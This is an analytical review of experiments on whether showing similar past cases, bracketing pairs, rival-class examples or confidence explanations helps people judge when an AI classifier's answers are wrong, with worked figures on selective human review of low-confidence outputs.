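*The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) evaluated an explanation component that adds a counter-case when the system's confidence falls below a threshold. The component also generates text explaining how the feature values in each case affect the classification. The preliminary evaluation had only 12 participants. Its main lesson was that correct answers matter for users' confidence, which notes of caution appeared to damage.

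Whether this damage to users' confidence is bad depends on how often the cautious answers are wrong. Suppose a system adds a note of caution to 100 answers and 30 of them are wrong, compared with only one in 20 of its other answers. Users should have less confidence in all 100, including the 70 that are right, because they can't tell which those are. A system that kept users equally confident in all its answers would leave them unaware that the cautious ones are wrong more often.

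The cautionary notes would do harm if they made people doubt answers that had no note, or if people stopped using a system that disclosed its limits but kept using one that disclosed less. Any of these reactions could lower overall confidence. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure confidence separately for answers that get a note and answers that don't, and compare each with confidence in the same answers when no notes are shown.

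### A test of the bracketing pair

*Cases are King* reports the closest test of bracketing cases. Gates and colleagues recruited 110 people, paid them $8 each, and kept the data from the 89 who correctly completed all 12 trials.

In each trial, a participant received the details of someone's visit to a bar and gave them to the system, which predicted whether that person was over the limit. The participant then saw one of four displays:

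- **Nearest case:** the most similar past drinker and that drinker's result.
- **Nearest case with a table:** the same, plus a short table of similarities and differences.
- **Nearest case with text:** the same information in sentences generated from a template.
- **Bracketing pair:** the most similar drinker over the limit and the most similar one under it.

Every participant saw each display three times and answered three questions about each prediction on a five-point scale: whether the explanation provided good information for assessing the system's decision-making (*goodness*), whether it was convincing (*convincingness*), and whether the participant would expect to trust the system's future decisions (*trust*).

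The researchers chose the 12 drinkers so that about half of the predictions would be wrong, and did not tell participants which ones. The drinkers also varied in how similar they were to the nearest case. The researchers thought a good explanation method would ideally tend to reveal likely errors and earn higher ratings for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

Unlike a black box with a separate case-based reasoner, the system here took its answer from the nearest case, so that case always agreed with the prediction, even when the prediction was wrong. For the drinker in Query 2, who had 4 units in 3.25 hours, the system would have answered "under" and shown C, who was under the limit. The bracketing pair would also have shown B, who was over the limit. It was the only display that gave participants any evidence against an answer.

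### What the ratings showed

Gates and colleagues expected the pair and the two similarity displays to do better than the nearest case alone because they contain more information, but the pair did worst. The choice of display had a small effect on all three ratings, accounting for between 5 and 7 per cent of the variation by the paper's measure of effect size.

In the first analysis, people rated the table higher than the pair on all three questions. They rated the nearest case alone higher than the pair on convincingness and trust, and the text higher than the pair on goodness and trust. After a second analysis controlled for whether the prediction was wrong and how similar the nearest case was, all three displays rated higher than the pair on every question.

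The table below gives each advantage in points on the five-point scale, with its 95 per cent confidence interval. The paper gives the intervals, and the first number in each cell is the midpoint of the interval.

| Advantage over the bracketing pair | Goodness | Convincingness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case alone | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.47) | 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55) | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.49) |
| Nearest case with a table | 0.38 (0.16 to 0.60) | 0.36 (0.11 to 0.61) | 0.30 (0.08 to 0.52) |
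| Nearest case with text | 0.37 (0.15 to 0.59) | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.26 (0.03 to 0.48) |

The differences are about a quarter to two fifths of a point, and several of the intervals only just exclude zero. The paper's percentages imply that 50 of the 89 participants rated the nearest case alone more convincing on average, 19 rated the pair more convincing, and 20 rated them equally. For trust, the figures were 45, 20 and 24.

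The other three displays did not differ significantly from one another. The paper recommends the table as helpful on all three questions based on its advantage over the pair, but the table was not significantly better than the nearest case alone. Gates and colleagues suggest that people could compare two drinkers without help. They still expect a similarity display to be useful in fields where the comparison is harder, and cite a study in which two experts on tablet formulation preferred pictures of the similarities to text.

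No display combined the pair with a table of similarities and differences. Readers who saw the pair had to compare the drinker with two other people, and they may have rated the pair lower because this took extra work or because it left the matter unsettled. The experiment can't separate these reasons.

The way the system found the case made no detectable difference to the ratings. Some participants entered all the details at once, while others answered a series of questions that narrowed the search, in one of two orders. Gates and colleagues had expected the questions to raise the ratings by making the search more transparent. They find the result encouraging for systems whose measure of similarity is hard to inspect, because people may not think less of the explanation. But if people judge the case and pay little attention to how it was found, their ratings may not reveal a search that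 uses the wrong features.

### Does a lower rating mean a worse display?

A display that exposes wrong answers should lower the ratings of those answers. The pair's lower average rating could therefore mean that the pair worked, that it failed, or that it made people slightly more doubtful about everything.

The overall average can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities, as an invented example shows. Suppose the nearest case alone has an average convincingness rating of 4.0 on right answers and 3.6 on wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, its overall average is 3.8. If the pair's overall average is 3.5, the difference is 0.3, as in the experiment. At least three patterns of ratings would produce that difference.

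| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Overall average | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case alone | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Pair, if it exposes errors | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Pair, if it spreads doubt evenly | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Pair, if it undermines good answers | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | −0.2 |

The pair would be by far the better display for finding mistakes in the "exposes errors" row, despite its lower average, but it would make mistakes harder to find in the "undermines good answers" row.

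Settling the matter would require testing the interaction between display and correctness, which is whether the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers is larger with the pair than with the nearest case alone. Gates and colleagues do not report this test. They use correctness as a covariate, a variable whose effect the analysis removes before comparing the displays. This yields a single difference between any two displays, which would be 0.3 in every row of the invented example.

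Correctness did have a significant effect on all three ratings, and similarity had one on convincingness and trust. Wrong predictions and dissimilar cases appear to have earned lower scores, but the paper leaves the direction of these effects for further study. If they did earn lower scores, participants could to some extent tell good answers from bad ones, but it would still be unclear whether the pair helped them or whether they relied on their own knowledge of drinking.

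The experiment produced the data needed for the missing test. Each display received 267 ratings on each question, roughly 133 of them on wrong predictions. But the margin of error for comparing two gaps would be about twice as large as for comparing two averages, or roughly half a point either way for convincingness. The gap in the "exposes errors" row changes by 0.6, so the test might have detected an effect that large but would probably have missed a smaller one.

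A low score also means different things on the three questions. A good display should score high on convincingness when the system's answer is right and low when it is wrong. Trust concerns the system's future decisions, so the ideal rating depends on how reliable the system is in general. A system that gets half of its two-way decisions wrong does no better than a coin toss, yet every display earned an average trust rating above the neutral midpoint of 3. Judging by these 12 predictions alone, participants trusted the system too much, and the pair brought their trust slightly closer to the right level. However, the researchers deliberately included many errors, and the system may do better on ordinary drinkers.

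The pair scored lowest on goodness, and this result is harder to explain away. An explanation that shows why an answer is doubtful gives good information for assessing it, so a successful pair should score well on goodness even when the prediction is wrong. Participants may have found the pair confusing, or they may have given one overall impression three times instead of answering three separate questions. Each rating came from a single question that relied on the everyday meaning of words such as "convincing" and "trust". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which compared several kinds of explanation in a study of 286 people, argues that researchers need shared, validated surveys for this reason, to compare methods.

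### An easy subject and a technical audience

Blood alcohol is a convenient subject for an experiment because almost everyone understands it, but that familiarity may make it a poor subject for testing a counterexample. A participant who knows that 6 units is a lot has less need of a second drinker to show where the limit is. Gates and colleagues suggest, as Doyle and colleagues also thought, that experts in a harder field might use the conflicting case to work out where the outcome changes. Neither experiment establishes this, and a harder field could also make two unfamiliar cases harder to compare than one.

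The participants were also unusually technical and well educated. About 90 per cent had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 70 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, and two thirds could program. Most said they were neutral or open towards trusting information from AI systems, but nearly all were concerned about how such systems reach their conclusions. The paper warns that its results may not apply to other groups, and suggests testing highly sceptical people.

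Participants' opinions of a display did not change significantly between the first and third time they saw it. This is weak evidence about long-term use, because nobody told them which predictions were wrong. A clerk who works with a system for months will learn the outcomes of some cases, and may come to value a display that warned of wrong predictions.

### Trust that matches performance

*Appropriate trust* is trust that follows how well a system performs. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, studied it with 33 participants, who saw a classifier's recommendation together with examples. The examples appeared either as images or as charts of their features, in a grid, a tree or a graph. They found that an explanation can lead to inappropriate trust if it is hard to understand. This may explain the bracketing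 pair's low scores, and it suggests testing clearer layouts before rejecting the pair.

*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) presents a method that explains a neural network's classification of an image by showing similar training images and highlighting the parts that match. In the user study, the highlighted explanations helped people judge more accurately whether ambiguous classifications were correct. The same kind of explanation without highlighting did not. People may therefore need to see what makes a past case relevant before it changes how they judge doubtful answers, at least for images, where they could otherwise compare the wrong details. In *Cases are King*, each drinker was described by only five features, which may be why the table of similarities added so little.

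Preference studies have continued with newer kinds of explanation, such as the informative semi-factuals that Aryal and Keane tested in 2026. Like most of the experiments above, their study shows which explanation people like, but not whether they would notice when the system's answer was wrong.

### Examples from the right class and from rival classes

A much larger study used drawings. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested explanations on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw a named object and a neural network tries to recognise it. They compared two kinds of explanation, both taken from the network's training drawings:

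- **Normative** examples come from the class that the user intended. Someone who tried to draw an avocado sees other people's avocados.
- **Comparative** examples come from rival classes. The same person sees the pears or potatoes that the drawing resembled.

When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion of it. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and may have surprised users.

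The higher capability ratings are odd, because the network had just failed. Seeing a page of good avocados may persuade people that their own drawing was at fault, and sometimes they will be right. But if the drawing was clear, the examples would have raised people's opinion of the network after it made a mistake. Comparative examples are better at revealing such a mistake. If a recognisable avocado appears next to potatoes that look nothing like it, the user learns that the network misjudged a clear drawing, and is right to rate it lower.

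This resembles the result for the bracketing pair, where people also approved less of the display with a rival outcome. A designer who chose displays by average rating would tend to remove evidence against the system.

The QuickDraw results apply only partly to black boxes that approve loans or read scans. QuickDraw users knew what they had meant to draw, so they knew when the network was wrong before they saw any examples. The study therefore measured how examples affect people's opinion of a known failure. A loan officer who sees a conflicting case doesn't know the correct answer and has to use the case to help find it.

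### Using cases to explain a confidence score

Past cases can also explain how sure a system is. Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, argue that a confidence score should be accurate and that people should be able to understand the method, see the reasons for a particular value, and predict how it will change as evidence accumulates. A neural network's probabilities for its answers don't meet this standard, because a small change in the input can make them jump unexpectedly.

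Their method treats the system that gives the advice as a black box and works in four steps:

1. It keeps a store of past cases with known outcomes. In the basic version, each new case replaces the oldest one, so the store follows changes in the data.
2. It selects the cases that are most similar to the query.
3. It separates them into those for which the present advice would have been correct, $S^+$, and those for which it would have been wrong, $S^-$.
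4. It adds up the weights of the first group, subtracts the weights of the second, and divides by the total weight.

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i \in S^+} w_i - \sum_{j \in S^-} w_j}{\sum_{i \in S^+} w_i + \sum_{j \in S^-} w_j}$$

The confidence runs from −1, when all the evidence is against the advice, to 1, when all of it is in favour. In the simplest version, every case has the same weight. Suppose the method uses the two nearest drinkers and the advice is "over". For Query 1, both A and B were over the limit, so the confidence is 1. For Query 2, B was over and C was under, so the confidence is 0. A second version gives closer cases more weight. C is closer to Query 2 than B is, so the confidence falls below 0, meaning the advice is more likely to be wrong than right.

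The same cases provide the explanation. For Query 2, the system can report that it found two similar drinkers, and that "over" would have been correct for one and wrong for the other. The user can then look at both cases, which is more informative than seeing the score alone. People could easily misread the score. For example, if eight out of ten equally weighted cases support the advice, the score is 0.6, not 0.8.

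Like the trust score, this measure doesn't show whether the cases are close to the query. Ten cases far from the query would still produce a confidence of 1 if they all had the same outcome, and the user would have to notice from the cases that none was a good match.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on several data sets and found that it could be as accurate as other confidence measures and more predictable. They then ran a qualitative study with operators who supervise a ship's autopilot. The system warns them when they need to intervene, for example because of the weather, and a missed warning could let an oil tanker break its connection to a rig. They also ran a quantitative online experiment about self-driving cars. They concluded that the idea of comparing a situation with past cases helps people understand how the system arrives at its confidence.

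Van der Waa and colleagues cite earlier research in which low confidence from a system made confident users doubt themselves, and other work suggesting that explaining the confidence value can reduce this effect. These findings may be relevant to the harm that Nugent and colleagues found from notes of caution. An operator who reads only "low confidence" cannot tell whether the doubt is justified. If the system adds that a similar ship drifted off position in similar winds, the operator can compare the two situations. However, an operator might understand where a warning comes from and still intervene at the wrong moment.

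## Experiments that measure people's decisions

An experiment can record whether an operator intervenes at the right moment, instead of asking what they thought of the warning. Participants see a system's answer, with or without past cases, and then accept it, reject it, or give their own answer. The researcher knows the true outcome, so they can mark every decision as right or wrong.

### Three measures

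The most common measure is the accuracy of the person and the system together, which is the share of final decisions that are correct. Two others divide the decisions by whether the system was right. One is the share of right answers that people accept, and the other is the share of wrong answers that they accept, which measures over-reliance. When people can only accept or reject, the three are related as follows:

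$$\text{accuracy} = (1-e)\,a_{\text{right}} + e\,(1-a_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $e$ is the share of the system's answers that are wrong, and $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the two acceptance rates.

Accuracy alone can hide a large difference between displays, as two invented ones show.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if half the answers are wrong | Accuracy if one in ten is wrong |
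|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display 1 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 84% |
| Display 2 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

In a test where half the answers are wrong, two displays can tie on overall accuracy even though people miss far more errors with one of them. The tie also depends on the share of wrong answers. Researchers usually include many wrong answers, because a participant who judges 30 answers from a system that is 90 per cent accurate would see only about three errors. To estimate the result at another error rate, readers need to know how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, because overall accuracy combines the two.

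The team's accuracy should also be compared with that of the person alone and the system alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "complementary performance" for cases where the person and the system together are more accurate than either alone. It notes that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the system alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team, so people in those studies would have done better to accept every answer. In the table, one answer in ten is wrong, so accepting every answer would give an accuracy of 90 per cent, which is higher than with either display.

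### When the examples support the answer

*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies with a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A second system, called a twin, took its feature weights from the network and used them to find the training images most similar to the one being classified. The researchers varied the network's error rate, from 3 to 60 per cent, and whether participants saw the similar images. Participants judged how correct and how reasonable each classification was, then rated the system as a whole.

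The only effect of the similar images was that people who saw them judged the network's mistakes to be less incorrect. The images did not improve trust, which began to fall at an error rate of about 3 per cent and kept falling as errors became more common. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), apparently an earlier account of part of this work, reports the same effect on how people judged mistakes in two experiments with 349 people.

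Participants rated correctness separately from reasonableness, and the neighbours made the network's mistakes seem more correct as well as more reasonable. The neighbours may have made the mistakes understandable, as mislabelled training images did for the 6 that a network read as a 0, but that would explain only the higher reasonableness ratings. Nearly everyone can read a digit without help, so the examples added little when the network was right. When it was wrong, they weakened a judgement that people could have made by looking at the digit.

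These were ratings, so they don't show how many wrong answers people would have accepted. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) comes closer by converting ratings into decisions. It counted a correctness rating of 4 or more as identifying an answer as correct, and a rating of 2 or less as identifying an error. The study compared familiar digits with digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to the participants. However, everyone saw three neighbours with every answer, so the comparison can't show what the neighbours contributed. The error rate was also high, at 43 per cent.

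Photographs of birds are a harder test, because most people can't tell one species of tern from another. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier studies in which people accepted or rejected a classifier's answer after seeing similar images from the predicted class. In one, by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), showing people similar images improved their decisions more than highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the classifier.

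Taesiri, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) built classifiers that compare images patch by patch, so that a match can rest on particular parts of a bird. But in their test with bird species, people accepted 81.5 per cent of the wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the query and the examples: a classifier usually confuses two species because they look alike, so images of the wrong species appear to confirm the answer.

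### Adding images of rival species

Nguyen and colleagues therefore developed probable-class nearest neighbours (PCNN), a method that shows the nearest training image from each of the classifier's most likely classes. If the classifier answers "Caspian tern", the user sees one Caspian tern and one bird from each of the next four most likely species. For birds, the right species was among the classifier's ten most likely 98.63 per cent of the time.

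The researchers tested the display on 60 lay people from their own institution. Each person judged 30 images, drawn from 300 that the researchers' classifier got right and 300 that it got wrong. With each answer, 33 people saw five images of the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one image from each of the five most likely species.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
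|---|---|---|---|
| Five images of the predicted species | 90.99% | 77.72% | 54.55% |
| One image from each of five species | 79.78% | 50.69% | 64.58% |

Seeing images of the rival species probably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, though it also led them to reject more right answers. The second group, which saw these images, rejected about 20 per cent of the right answers and 49 per cent of the wrong ones. If the first group had rejected extra answers at random until it also rejected about 20 per cent of the right ones, it would have rejected only about 32 per cent of the wrong ones.

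Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier is wrong. It was right about 88.59 per cent of the birds in the full test set, compared with half of those in the experiment. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates on the full test set, their accuracy would be about 83 per cent with images of one species and 76 per cent with images of rival species, both lower than if they accepted every answer. Images of rival species would give higher accuracy than images of one species only if more than about 29 per cent of the classifier's answers were wrong. These figures are rough, because people might well reject fewer answers if they saw fewer errors.

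Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Out of 1,000 answers at the classifier's normal accuracy, the rival images would lead people to catch about 31 more errors and reject about 99 more right answers. That would be worthwhile if missing an error did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, as it might with a medical scan. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the display should not reduce confidence so much that it harms decisions, especially urgent ones.

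The rival images can also improve accuracy without a person's involvement. The researchers trained a second network, the comparator, to judge whether two photographs show the same class. Their method multiplies the classifier's confidence in each candidate class by the comparator's score for that class's nearest image. In an invented example, the classifier gives Caspian tern a confidence of 0.5 and elegant tern 0.3, and the comparator scores their images 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.10 and 0.27, so the answer changes to elegant tern. The method raised the accuracy of the best bird classifier from 85.83 to 88.59 per cent, and that of a weaker one from 62.98 to 74.46 per cent.

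When the researchers ranked the candidate species with an ordinary similarity measure, based only on how close their nearest images were in the classifier's internal features, accuracy was 60.20 per cent, compared with 87.72 per cent using the comparator's scores alone. A user who picks the species with the most similar image by that measure would therefore often be wrong. The comparison depends on small details, which may be why people with no knowledge of birds still accepted half of the errors.

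### Showing how the system did on similar cases

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared similar examples with explanations based on features. Half of their 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Each participant went through the following stages:

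1. They practised on five people and learned the correct answers.
2. They judged 16 people without help.
3. They judged the same 16 people again with the system's answers, thinking aloud as they worked. Eight answers came with each kind of explanation, and three of each eight were wrong.

The feature-based explanation showed how strongly each detail or word had counted for or against the answer. The example-based explanation showed the two most similar people in the training data, with the system's prediction and the true outcome for each, so the participant could see whether the system had been right about those two people.

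The table gives the share of correct decisions, which the paper's counts allow one to divide by whether the system was right.

| Task and explanation | When the system was right | When the system was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, features | 56 of 65 (86%) | 7 of 39 (18%) | 60.6% |
| Income, examples | 59 of 65 (91%) | 15 of 39 (38%) | 71.1% |
| Profession, features | 58 of 65 (89%) | 9 of 39 (23%) | 64.4% |
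| Profession, examples | 55 of 65 (85%) | 19 of 39 (49%) | 71.2% |

Without help, participants were right 61.1 per cent of the time on income and 60 per cent on professions, and the system was right 62.5 per cent of the time on the people in the test. With examples, participants and the system together were right more often than either alone, so they achieved complementary performance. Participants did more than copy the nearest neighbour's true outcome, which would have made them right 63 per cent of the time on income and 60 per cent on professions.

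However, the evidence is weak. The improvement over working alone was only marginally significant for income (p = 0.07) and just significant for professions (p = 0.04), and Chen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. No condition showed people the system's answers without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from the answers alone. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

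The participants' spoken thoughts showed three ways of overruling the system. Some participants already had a strong view of the outcome. For example, one ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that hauling goods could pay well. Others used their knowledge of particular features to find fault with the explanation or to argue that an example was not similar. Still others noticed that the system was unreliable, most often because it had been wrong about both of the similar people.

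This last signal seems to account for most of the benefit. In the 78 decisions where participants saw examples and the system was wrong, they did well only if the system had also been wrong about both examples.

| System's predictions for the two similar people | Decisions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |

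Participants with feature-based explanations made the correct decision in 16 of 78 chances (21 per cent), which is close to the last two rows. Double mistakes also raised no false alarms. In the 130 decisions where participants saw examples and the system was right, it had never been wrong about both examples. These signals were not assigned at random, so the people with double mistakes may have been easier to judge for some other reason. But the pattern fits the local accuracy that Olsson and colleagues calculated for steel plates, and the examples let users see this kind of information.

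A system usually makes the same prediction for very similar people, so when it was wrong about both of the similar people shown in the experiment, both cases usually contradicted its answer. When it was wrong about only one, one case usually supported the answer and the other contradicted it, as always happens in a bracketing pair. Participants then did no better than when the system had been right about both. If divided evidence rarely changes people's decisions, a bracketing pair may need more information to be persuasive, such as the system's prediction for each case or a count of the other neighbours.

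Examples could also teach people something new. One participant correctly rejected the answer "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did the biographies of two professors shown as examples. Feature-based explanations tended to disrupt participants' own judgement, particularly when they had little confidence in it. Some deferred to the system because they could find nothing wrong with the explanation.

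Chen and colleagues expect examples to especially help people who know little about a subject, because spotting a double mistake takes no expertise. The five participants who did worst on their own improved from 43.8 to 52.5 per cent with examples. This is weak support for the idea, because people picked for low scores tend to do better the next time, and these five also had the system's answers the second time.

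### One example from each class

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested a display that looks much like a bracketing pair. Participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or what kind of trees covered a piece of land. The researchers compared four kinds of explanation in randomised experiments to see whether each helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree.

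Wang and Yin found no evidence that an example-based display led to better decisions than feature-based explanations, and it was worse at matching people's reliance to the model's correctness. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the display always showed one case that the model put in the same class as the query and one that it put in a different class. This result is the most direct reason not to assume that showing both kinds of case will help.

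Unusually, Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had classified correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that this removed the signal that participants in their own study found most useful. They also suspect that the examples were not always very similar to the query.

Suppose that, in the drinking example, a black box answers "over" for Query 2, the drinker who had 4 units in 3.25 hours, and also for C, whose blood test was under the limit. C is the best reason to doubt the answer for Query 2, because C is the nearest neighbour and the black box was wrong about C. Wang and Yin's rule would exclude C. The user would instead see a less similar drinker who was under the limit, and would probably dismiss the difference in outcome.

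Their result therefore counts against one version of the pair, and a version that keeps the model's mistakes might do better. Results for other kinds of explanation have also been mixed. In a meta-analysis, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) observe that explanations improved decisions in some studies and had negligible effects in others.

### Explaining confidence with an invented case

A display can also show what would make a system less sure. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, search for a version of the query that gets the same prediction with a different level of confidence. A user might ask why the confidence is 57.8 per cent instead of below 45 per cent. The method then looks for the $x'$ that minimises

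$$\lVert x - x' \rVert + |U(x') - T|$$

Here $x$ is the query, $U(x')$ is the system's confidence in its prediction for the altered version $x'$, and $T$ is the threshold the user asks about. The first term keeps the changes small, and the second keeps the new confidence near the threshold. The new confidence must also fall on the side of the threshold that the user asked about, and the predicted class must stay the same.

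In their example, the system predicts that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. Its confidence would fall to 42.1 per cent if he had a skilled specialist job and to 30.1 per cent if he were a manager, but the prediction would not change. (Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities of the two classes, so a low figure does not mean that the other class is more likely.)

Le and colleagues recruited 180 people, half for predictions about income and half for predictions about whether employees would leave their jobs. In each half, 30 people saw no explanation, 30 saw altered versions in a table, and 30 saw a graph of how the confidence changed with one feature. Each participant answered ten questions about which of three people the system would be most confident about. They earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 2 for a wrong one, and lost none for saying there was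 not enough information.

In both subjects, both kinds of explanation improved people's scores and their trust in the system. People's understanding of the system did not differ significantly between the table and the graph, but they rated the graph higher for trust and satisfaction on the income task.

People often treated the altered versions as past cases. In one question, the system's confidence that an employee would leave rose as the daily pay rate fell. The choices were 200, 201 and 247, so the correct answer was 200. One participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, the rate with the highest confidence in the example. Others said they could not learn enough about a laboratory technician from an example about a sales representative. Le and colleagues recommend graphs for numeric features, since showing a few examples led people to look for the closest match and miss the trend.

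The study measured how well people could predict the system's confidence, but not whether the system's predictions were correct. Le and colleagues leave studying people's decisions to future work. The rise in trust is hard to interpret because participants had learned how the system's confidence varied but had no evidence that it was justified.

For Query 2, Le and colleagues' method might show that the system would be less sure of "over" if the drinker had drunk less. This altered case, like the imaginary drinker, has no real outcome, so it can explain misplaced confidence but can't challenge the answer. The retrieved pair can challenge it because it contains C, who was under the limit.

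### Preferences and performance

Chen and colleagues also asked their participants which explanation they preferred. Eleven chose features, ten chose examples, and five had no preference. Of the eleven who preferred features, seven had made better decisions with examples. Examples took more effort, and some participants liked the highlighted words because they made a biography quicker to scan. But the highlighting could also stop people from forming their own view of the biography.

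Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found a similar conflict. Making people think harder before they relied on a system, for instance by slowing them down, led them to rely on it more appropriately but like the experience less.

This makes it risky to reject the bracketing pair on the basis of its lower ratings from Gates and colleagues' participants. Those participants did not have to accept or reject the predictions, so nobody knows whether the pair improved their decisions. Examples from rival classes improved the decisions of Nguyen and colleagues' participants in the test. However, the two experiments used very different subjects and displays, so the results for birds don't show whether the pair would improve decisions about drinkers.

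General ratings of a system, such as trust, can also miss an effect on how people judge individual answers. In Kenny and colleagues' experiment, showing people similar past cases did not change their trust in the digit classifier, but it made the classifier's mistakes seem more correct to them.

### Separating the pair from the extra information

A bracketing pair contains one more case than a single neighbour, so people might decide differently because they saw a conflicting outcome or because they had more to read. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the pair. Chen and colleagues always showed the two nearest people, whatever their outcomes, and Wang and Yin compared their pair with other kinds of explanation.

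Nguyen and colleagues came closest, because both of their groups saw five images. But one group saw four rival species in place of four images of the predicted species. People in that group may have rejected more right answers because the rivals looked plausible, or because they had only one image to support the answer. Showing five candidates may also affect people differently from showing two.

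A cleaner experiment would assign people at random to four displays:

- the system's answer alone
- the answer with the nearest supporting case
- the answer with the two nearest supporting cases
- the answer with one supporting case and one conflicting case.

For Query 1, the third display would show cases A and B, and the fourth would show cases A and C. Comparing people's decisions under the second and third displays would measure the effect of an extra case, and comparing their decisions under the third and fourth would measure the effect of the conflicting outcome.

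Such an experiment need not be very large. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 55 to 45 per cent would take roughly 390 decisions about wrong answers for each display. If each person judged 12 answers, half of them wrong, that would be about 65 people per display. The real number would be higher because decisions made by the same person tend to be similar.

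None of these studies used free-text answers from a language model, for which alternative answers are harder to find. A bird classifier scores each of 200 species, so a designer can easily show the next most likely ones. Free text comes with no such list, so the designer would have to ask the model for alternatives or retrieve past questions that had different answers. The user would then have to decide whether a past question was similar enough to the new one for its answer to count, which is much harder than comparing two drinkers by units of alcohol and hours.

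## Directing attention to risky outputs

As Nguyen and colleagues' bird experiment suggests, a display that leads people to reject more answers does the most good where many of the answers are wrong. Gates and colleagues proposed showing cases only when confidence is low, and a team of reviewers could put that into practice in four steps:

1. Give every answer a confidence score.
2. Rank the answers from the lowest score to the highest.
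3. Starting with the lowest score, flag as many answers as the reviewers have time to examine.
4. Retrieve and show past cases for the flagged answers only.

If a reviewer has time for only one of the two drinkers, Query 2 comes first because its ratio of distances is one third, against 6 for Query 1. The reviewer then sees Query 2 with cases B and C, and nobody examines Query 1. When answers arrive one at a time instead of in a batch, the designer needs a fixed cut-off, such as the score below which 15 per cent of last month's answers fell. The number of flags will then vary from day to day.

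### An example with a limited review budget

Suppose a black box gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers can examine 150. The system flags the 150 answers with the lowest scores, and 60 of these are wrong. The other 40 errors are among the 850 answers that nobody examines.

The reviewers correct 70 per cent of the 60 flagged errors, which leaves 18. They also wrongly overturn 5 per cent of the 90 flagged answers that were right, which adds 4.5 errors on average. The total is 40 + 18 + 4.5 = 62.5 errors. In general:

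$$\text{errors left} = E - r f + o\,(n - f)$$

Here $E$ is the number of errors at the start, $n$ is the number of flagged answers, and $f$ is the number of flagged answers that are wrong. Reviewers correct a share $r$ of the wrong answers they examine and overturn a share $o$ of the right ones. In the table, the quality of the flag and the skill of the reviewers vary, but $o$ stays at 5 per cent.

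| Errors among the 150 flagged answers | Reviewers correct 50% | Reviewers correct 70% | Reviewers correct 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (no better than picking at random) | 99.25 | 96.25 | 93.25 |
| 30 | 91 | 85 | 79 |
| 60 | 74.5 | 62.5 | 50.5 |
| 80 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 31.5 |

In this example, perfecting the flag would help slightly more than perfecting the reviewers. Perfect reviewers with the original flag would leave 40 errors, while the original reviewers with a flag that caught every error would leave 32.5. The benefit of improving either one also depends on how good the other is. Raising the reviewers' correction rate from 50 to 90 per cent removes only 6 more errors when the flag is no better than chance, but 32 more when it catches 80 errors.

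If these reviewers examined all 1,000 answers and corrected and introduced errors at the same rates, they would correct 70 errors and introduce 45. That would leave 75 errors, compared with 62.5 when they examine only the flagged answers. Review corrects more errors than it introduces only where more than about 6.7 per cent of the answers are wrong. The error rate is 40 per cent among the flagged answers but 4.7 per cent among the rest, so reviewing the rest would add errors overall.

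The rejection rates for rival images in the bird experiment (about 49 per cent of the wrong answers and 20 per cent of the right ones) give a more extreme result. If every rejected error were corrected, showing those images with all 1,000 answers would raise the number of errors from 100 to about 233, while showing them with only the 150 flagged answers would lower it to about 89. This strongly supports selective display, but only if people reject answers at the same rates whether one in ten or four in ten are wrong.

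### Likelihood and cost

Ranking answers by confidence treats all errors as equally harmful. The expected loss from an answer is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm it would do if wrong. Ranking by expected loss can reverse the order, as it does for these three invented loan decisions.

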